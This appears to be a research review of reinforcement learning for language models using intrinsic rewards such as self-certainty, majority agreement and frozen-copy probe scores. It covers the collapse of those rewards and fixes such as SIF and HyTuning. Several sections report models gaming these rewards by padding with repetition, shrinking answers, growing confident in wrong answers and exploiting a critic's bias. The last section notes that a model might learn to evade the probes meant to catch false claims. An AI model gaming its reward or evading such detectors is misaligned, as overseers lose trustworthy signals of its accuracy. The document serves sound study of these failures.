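Training with self-certainty as the reward worked nearly as well on maths as training with the answer key, and better on programming, although all of these runs trained only on maths. A smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters improved even more. Before training, it produced mostly repetitive text and solved 0.2% of GSM8K problems, but it reached 71.1% after training with self-certainty. Since this reward doesn't use the answer key, the model had probably learned to express abilities it already had.

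### The sharpening theorem

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, proved a theorem about what the agreement reward does to a model's answers. The analysis assumes that training maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β sets how strongly the second term holds the policy π near a reference policy. The best policy for this objective multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Responses with the majority answer have r = 1 and all others have r = 0. If the majority answer starts with probability p, a full update therefore gives it

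p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by 2.72. Suppose a model gives one answer 40% of the time and another 35%, with the rest spread over many others.

| Full updates | Majority answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

The numbers are the same whichever answer is right. If the second answer is right, three updates reduce the model's chance of solving the problem from 35% to 4%, while the agreement among its answers more than doubles.

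Each update in this example takes the latest policy as its reference. If the reference stayed fixed at the original model, the majority answer's probability would stop rising at 0.64. But a common setting is β = 0.005, which makes the multiplier e²⁰⁰, so even a fixed reference would barely limit the change. Real training moves only part of the way towards the best policy at each step.

The theorem makes two assumptions:

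- the majority answer stays the same throughout training;
- its probability rises with every update.

The analysis concludes that the probability of the majority answer converges to 1. The second assumption doesn't guarantee this by itself, since a probability could rise forever and still level off at 0.5. The remaining gap eventually shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per update, though strictly this rate describes full updates. The final policy gives only the majority answer and keeps the original proportions among the lines of reasoning that lead to it. When He and colleagues extend the analysis to certainty rewards, they find that these also sharpen the model's initial preferences.

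The theorem explains early gains better than later collapse. If it held for every problem, accuracy would rise to the share of problems on which the initial majority answer was right, then stay there. For accuracy to fall close to zero, majority answers that were right must become wrong, which violates the first assumption. This can happen because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on one changes its answers to others.

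### Rise and fall

He et al. trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 17,000 maths problems with the agreement reward. On three sets of competition problems, it at first matched or beat the same model trained on correct answers. Later, agreement kept rising while accuracy fell, and the reward matched correctness less and less often.

Further experiments tested whether poor settings were to blame by varying the sampling temperature, batch size, penalty strength and number of answers per problem for five rewards: agreement, self-certainty, token entropy, average log-probability and the probability of the whole response. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Even with the most stable combination, the model collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. These results can't rule out a better setting, but the collapse was clearly not due to one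 careless choice.

The rewards failed in different ways. One reward was the probability of the whole response. This is the product of the token probabilities, so it favours short responses. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a 100-token response scores 0.37 and a 10-token response scores 0.90. The model trained on this reward became more confident, and its answers were too short.

Averaging over tokens removes this advantage but lets the model raise its score by padding. Suppose a 100-token solution has an average log-probability of −0.5. Adding 900 tokens of predictable repetition, each with a log-probability of −0.01, raises the average to −0.06. Training on either token entropy or average log-probability led to repetitive text. With self-certainty or agreement as the reward, the decline was more gradual, and training completed a full pass through the data without collapsing.

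He and colleagues also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding average log-probability. In 22 runs, the model's preferred answer stayed right or wrong, and the model just became more confident in it. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the sample with the highest reward was usually correct.

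Training on a problem could still help with others. In six runs where the highest-reward sample was usually wrong, the model learned to solve two problems it wasn't training on. But these were the same two that had already changed from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly, so they may have been unusually easy to learn.

Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse with the agreement reward also tended to gain more from ordinary training on correct answers, which made the time until collapse a useful measurement. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the models lasted between 14 and 195 steps. Measuring this required no answer key and processed less than a fifth as many tokens as training all seven models normally.

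### High certainty with no right answers

Lu, Yang and colleagues (October 2026) give the clearest example of a model's certainty rising while its accuracy falls. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, they trained Qwen3-1.7B with its self-certainty as the reward. Between steps 30 and 80, its average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5, while its accuracy on held-out maths problems fell from 73.4% to zero. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy also fell to zero as its self-certainty rose.

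One problem asks for the sum of the proper divisors of 284, and then for the sum of the proper divisors of the result. The first sum is 1 + 2 + 4 + 71 + 142 = 220, and the second is 284. At its best point in training, the Qwen model solved this with an average self-certainty of 93.7. After further training, it calculated that 284 / 2 = 142 but left 142 off its list of divisors. It checked the incomplete list repeatedly and got the answer wrong, with an average self-certainty of 101.6.

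Lu and colleagues constructed a tiny model in which self-certainty training must cause such a rise and fall. The model's first token commits it to a common wrong answer, a right answer or a rare wrong answer. The model is least certain of the text that follows if it chose the common wrong answer, and most certain if it chose the rare one. Training multiplies the starting probabilities of the three answers, in the order listed, by 1, e^θ and e^(2θ), then rescales them to sum to 1. θ grows as training continues.

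| θ | Common wrong answer | Right answer | Rare wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.73 |

Training first moves the model from the common mistake to the right answer, then to the rare mistake. An agreement reward would have reinforced the common mistake from the start. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that real language models are far more complicated, but the example shows that a certainty reward can favour wrong answers even when accuracy improves early in training.

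Their proposed fix, SIF (selective internal feedback), compares responses by their certainty profiles instead of a single average. It sorts the tokens of each response from most to least certain, then averages the certainty in each of ten 100-token windows spread along this ranking. One response beats another if its average is higher in at least eight of the ten windows. A response gets a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the other eligible responses to the same problem, and 0 otherwise. Training excludes responses shorter than 550 tokens and groups in which every response has the same reward.

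The table shows average accuracy over 12 sets of maths and science problems. SIF's figures come from the end of training. The figures for the other rewards come from each run's best checkpoint, selected with an answer key, which gives them an advantage.

| Model | No training | Self-certainty | SIF | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 24.9% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
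| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

Simpler changes did not work as well. Giving a reward of 1 to the two responses with the highest average self-certainty raised accuracy to 75.9%, but accuracy then fell to 6.1%. Randomly discarding 40% of the responses slowed the decline, though accuracy still ended at 15.1%.

SIF is a substantial improvement, but these runs lasted only 115 steps, while He and colleagues' most stable run collapsed after about 1,000. The accuracy of SIF's training responses had already fallen from 75.2% midway through training to 71.1% at the end. The reward still comes entirely from comparing the model's own certainties, so SIF may only delay the collapse. The models were also small, and each of the simpler changes had only one run.

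### Certainty rewards for programming

Programs are usually checked with tests instead of an answer key, but tests also take a lot of work to write. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems with four certainty rewards. With all four, accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose early and then declined. With self-certainty, it peaked at 15.2% around step 50 and fell to 9.3% by step 200. With token entropy, it reached 16.6% at step 30, briefly above the 15.4% that a model trained with real tests reached at step 100.

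In the main comparison, answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, compared with about 5,300 for the model trained with tests. Most of the lost text was reasoning. In some other runs, answers grew almost to the 8,192-token limit. A small penalty for moving away from the original model slowed the self-certainty run's decline but did not prevent it.

Jin and colleagues also compared the model's certainty about right and wrong programs after training. Self-certainty training had raised certainty for both and narrowed the gap between them, so certainty distinguished right programs less well than it did in the model trained with tests. The reward had therefore weakened the link between certainty and correctness that made certainty seem a reasonable reward.

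Some of the damage was hard to reverse. When Jin and colleagues took a self-certainty run from step 50 and trained it for 40 more steps with real tests, it reached 15.1%, about the same as training with tests from the beginning. When they did this from step 105, it reached only 12.0%. A token-entropy run recovered better from step 105, reaching 14.8%. Certainty can replace tests for a short warm-up, but the researchers found no significant benefit over using tests throughout.

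### Small data sets and mixed rewards

Training on a small set of problems can avoid collapse. He and colleagues trained a model with the agreement reward for 600 steps on random subsets of their maths problems. Performance remained stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the model learned to exploit the reward. Training on a competition's 40 problems without their answers improved accuracy on those problems and on another competition, with no collapse. Developers can use this test-time training to adapt a model to the problems it has to solve.

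He and colleagues suggest that the model overfits a small set of problems with only local changes to its parameters. After 600 steps, its divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. In an extreme test, they chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong. Agreement rose and the majority answers in training were soon all wrong, but accuracy on two other sets of problems still improved. This supports test-time training as a practical method. It also makes better test scores poor evidence that agreement tracked correctness, because scores improved here even though agreement did not track it.

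Small data sets gave less protection against decline in programming than in maths. When Jin and colleagues trained on the 279 problems of LiveCodeBench, the decline was slower, but the self-certainty run's score on those problems still fell from 16% to 10%. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier results, because their set was larger than the maths sets on which training stayed stable, and they rewarded certainty instead of agreement.

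Certainty can also be useful as a minor part of a reward based on correctness. *Know When to Explore* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) adds a term that rewards lower certainty on problems the model gets wrong more than 40% of the time, so that it tries other approaches, and higher certainty on easier problems. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, presumably by mistake.) Accuracy was 2.9 percentage points higher on the 2024 AIME and 1.3 points higher on the 2025 AIME than with GRPO on correctness alone. When every answer to a problem is wrong, correctness gives GRPO no training signal, but the certainty term still can.

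*Less Data Approximates More* (Ma, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines self-certainty with a small number of verified solutions. The researchers used their method, HyTuning, to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 3,000 cybersecurity questions without answers and 100 with checked reasoning. For the checked questions, HyTuning measures whether each step of the model's reasoning makes its final answer more likely. If the steps add little, training relies more on the verified solution and less on self-certainty. The model averaged 54.1% accuracy over four sets of questions, compared with 49.4% for self-certainty alone and 47.8% for learning only from the verified solutions.

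They also measured errors among the most confident 5% of answers to 500 cybersecurity questions. The table gives a score on which lower is better. Confidence comes either from self-certainty or from a separate measure that training did not reward.

| Training | Ranked by self-certainty | Ranked by the separate measure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3 | 65.0 |
| Self-certainty only | 24.9 | 28.3 |
| HyTuning | 12.4 | 6.8 |

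Even training on self-certainty alone made the most confident answers more reliable, partly because the model got more questions right overall. HyTuning's advantage over self-certainty alone is harder to explain that way, because it was only about three percentage points more accurate on these 500 questions. The verified solutions seem to have kept certainty more closely connected to correctness. But the most confident 5% is only 25 answers, and four of HyTuning's 25 were still wrong when answers were ranked by the separate measure.

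### Reading a frozen copy

Training can also use a reward that comes from inside a network without changing the part that produces it. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter Google model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, labeled individual claims as supported or false, and the researchers trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict these labels.

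One pair of probes finds claims in the text and estimates whether they are false. When a claim looks false, the model receives a separate prompt to keep, retract or correct it. Another pair of probes scores the retractions and corrections, and this score is the main part of the reward. During training, these reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new text. The model can therefore raise its reward only by writing different text, not by changing how its own activations represent that text.

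The full system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of that reduction, 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself, 35 from the effect of inserted corrections on the text that followed, and 13 from the corrections themselves. The original model made about 31% fewer false claims when it used the same detectors and inserted its own corrections, so roughly half of the improvement did not require training on the reward. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 to have Gemini check every correction.

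The probes also captured information that the model could not express well when prompted. Choosing among 256 possible corrections by probe score had a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than choosing by Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10.

A detector that reads the model under training can stop measuring what it was built to detect. Prasad and colleagues therefore also tested their reward probes on the trained model's own activations. Choosing the best of 32 corrections worked about equally well with either set of activations, so the probes still ranked corrections about as well. This test doesn't show whether their scores were still calibrated as probabilities.

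Freezing the reader also can't prevent the model from finding text that the reader overrates. In the *Unlocking the Critic* experiments, where a frozen critic's score was the reward for maths, the policy exploited the critic's bias towards short answers within 100 updates. Prasad and colleagues made this harder by multiplying the probe score by ratings for readability and relevance. They also checked whether the trained model was making fewer claims, and found that it made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with the original's 63.6. However, Gemini supplied both the labels for the probes and the final evaluation, so its systematic mistakes could affect both, although the researchers audited its labels by hand. Training lasted 360 steps, and they accept that with more optimization, evading the probes could become easier than learning to be accurate.
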